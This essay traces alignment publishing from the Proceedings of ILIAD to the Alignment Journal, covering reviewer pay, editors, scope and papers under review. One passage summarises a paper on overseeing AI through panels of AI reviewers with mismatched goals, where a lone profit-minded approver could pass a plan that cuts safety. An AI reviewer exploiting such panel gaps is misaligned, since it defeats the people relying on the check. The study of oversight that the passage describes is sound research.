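About 120 people came to Iliad's first Berkeley conference in 2024, and its organisers decided to publish some of the papers. They hoped to bring academia and the Alignment Forum closer together, and in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) they described what each side disliked about the other.

Some academics thought alignment research was sloppy. They complained that alignment researchers reinvented existing ideas, neglected earlier literature, avoided their strongest critics and could be arrogant. Some alignment researchers thought academia was unacceptably slow and too concerned with credentials. They also thought academics preferred making small advances to tackling hard problems, and were reluctant to criticise misleading work in public.

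The organisers thought many of these complaints were substantially true but often aimed at the wrong targets. Schwarz's comments support the academics on earlier literature, since Fisher and Gauthier had both proposed something close to functional decision theory. The alignment researchers have a point about speed: Kenny Easwaran's classification of Newcomb problems, for example, took six years to get from a talk to a journal. People in the field expect AI to change greatly within a few years, so a result may no longer matter by the time a journal prints it.

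Reviewing for the first issue of the *Proceedings* was slow, even outside academia. The issue contained nine workshop papers and came out more than eight months after the conference. The organisers called this delay silly and set a two-month limit for the next issue. They had also randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise, and it was hard to apply a consistent standard.

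Assigning reviewers at random is a serious weakness if the aim is to convince outsiders. A probability theorist who sees that a paper on logical induction has passed review will want to know that someone with similar expertise checked the proofs. The organisers were satisfied with the quality of the papers and relieved to receive enough of them, but an outsider would have had to take their word for it or judge the papers themselves.

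For the second issue, from the 2025 conference, reviewers could earn $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper received another $100 for writing a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses.

One of these summaries covers a paper by Abram Demski on what makes a decision problem fair. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem. Schwarz had objected that no independent definition of fairness supported this claim. Punishing an agent simply for using a particular theory is clearly unfair, but people disagree about what else is. For example, a causal decision theorist may call Newcomb's problem unfair because the payoff depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't control.

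Demski offered a formal definition and used it to study updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making any observations. This theory is closely related to functional decision theory. He proved that in certain fair problems, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, as long as it trusts itself to follow its own advice. In a signed summary, the reviewer Daniel Herrmann wrote that the definition might be useful for decision theory more broadly. He also warned that the theorems need strong assumptions, that some readers may find the proofs anticlimactic, and that Demski had designed the framework for updateless theories, which limits its use in deciding between them and their rivals.

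A sceptical philosopher would learn more from that summary than from the paper's acceptance. It also addresses the sort of question Schwarz had raised about fairness, although Demski was developing an idea of Yudkowsky's. The paper got this scrutiny without a university's help, since the conference took place at Lighthaven in Berkeley.

### A journal instead of a venue

Some of the people behind the *Proceedings* went on to plan a permanent journal, the Alignment Journal, which is meant to make the best alignment research recognisable to outsiders, including funders and researchers in neighbouring fields. Its founders thought workshops were a poor way to do this because they are expensive to attend, filter badly for quality, and don't give researchers a formal publication to help their careers. They preferred a journal to a conference partly because they could recruit reviewers from other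 disciplines, instead of relying on whoever had submitted a paper.

In 2026 the Alignment Journal announced a board of eight senior editors, who control its academic decisions, and seven advisers. At least five of the editors have posts at universities, including MIT, Stanford, Toronto and University College London. The advisers include Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who took up AI safety, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson. Their reputations can make a new journal more credible before it has a record of publishing good papers.

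The scope suits agent foundations, which is listed as a welcome topic alongside decision theory and game theory. A paper must make a claim that would still matter without its references to particular AI models, datasets or tests. This rules out a study that only reports how often one model cheats, but a theorem about embedded agents could easily qualify. The editors also want negative results, such as impossibility proofs and attempts at a formal theory that failed for a clear reason. These could spare a newcomer months of work on an approach that others have abandoned.

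The editors require that a paper's claims be correct, that they improve our understanding of intelligent systems, and that the paper be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The third criterion is a sensible way to save readers' time, but it means that a logician can infer from acceptance that a proof is sound and that people in alignment want to read it, but not that other logicians should read it.

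The Alignment Journal planned to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one proposed schedule, a reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, with that total doubled for an excellent review. They would also get $100 for each week they finished before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the public summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, finished two weeks early and with the summary, would earn $1,000 + $200 + $300, or $1,500.

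Paying reviewers might persuade a busy professor to read carefully and quickly. The founders recognised that it could also make outsiders suspicious if it looks like a way for researchers to share out charitable donations. Payment doesn't depend on whether the review is favourable. But the first year's money came from an AI safety fund, and the journal belongs to Principles of Intelligence, which is also Iliad's parent. The journal expects to become independent later, which would help to reassure academics that the field isn't certifying its own work.

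Young researchers have more to lose by publishing in the journal. It is archival, so authors can't publish the same paper in another journal. A postdoc must decide whether a hiring committee will respect one it has probably never heard of. The founders planned to register papers and authors in the standard academic databases, which would make the papers easy to find and cite but wouldn't make a committee respect them.

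On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal was open for submissions. An undated version of the journal's home page lists four papers under review and none published. Together, the four papers need nine reviewers and have three. Anyone can volunteer to review a paper, so an outsider who disagrees with the field can easily take part if the editors accept the offer.

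Two of the four papers are on long-standing topics in agent foundations. One extends a theorem that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its world. It drops the earlier version's assumptions that the agent never acts at random and can see everything relevant.

The other paper concerns a person who can't check everything an AI proposes and delegates the job to a panel of AI reviewers. It's possible that no reviewer shares the person's goals. Suppose you care equally about profit and safety, one reviewer cares only about profit, and another cares only about safety. If both must approve and they vote honestly, no approved proposal will reduce either profit or safety. If one approval is enough, the reviewer who cares about profit can let through a plan that adds 1 to profit and takes 5 from safety. With two reviewers of each kind, the panel can safely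 ignore one objection, because any three approvals include at least one from each kind. The paper gives an exact condition for such a panel to be safe. This is a version of the embedded agent's problem of trusting a more capable successor, in a form that a game theorist would recognise.

### Were the hosts already sympathetic?

At least five of the journal's 15 editors and advisers had organised or taught at a hosted meeting: Jan Kulveit, Victoria Krakovna, Daniel Murfet, Marcus Hutter and Vanessa Kosoy. All five were working on AI or its safety before those meetings, and the founders would probably have thought of them anyway, so the overlap is only weak evidence that the meetings helped to build a network of respectable researchers.

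The same problem affects the hosts. Price had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk before he helped organise the Cambridge conference, and Kulveit, Murfet and the Sydney institute also had ties to AI safety before they became hosts. All of them agreed to host because they already took the subject seriously, so their involvement can't show that hosting made them do so.

Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon advises the journal, so he is willing to be publicly associated with alignment research, but there is no sign that he was involved in the two Pittsburgh conferences. If he wasn't, the conferences don't explain his support for the field.

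A sympathetic host can still influence colleagues who are less convinced. Joyce and Hájek might have ignored an invitation from a nonprofit in Berkeley, but one from Ahmed and Price would have been hard to dismiss. One could measure the effect by identifying papers that grew out of talks at hosted meetings and counting citations from people who had never attended such a meeting. The special issue of *Synthese* would be the natural place to start, although the workshop organisers also edited it. Easwaran's classification of Newcomb problems would be a particularly good test, because philosophers and AI researchers both have reasons to use it.

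The best evidence that hosting made a difference is that Hájek helped to organise the workshop in Canberra four years after speaking in Cambridge. He presumably thought well of the Cambridge meeting if he gave up time to arrange another, although the one in Canberra had no speakers from the alignment community.
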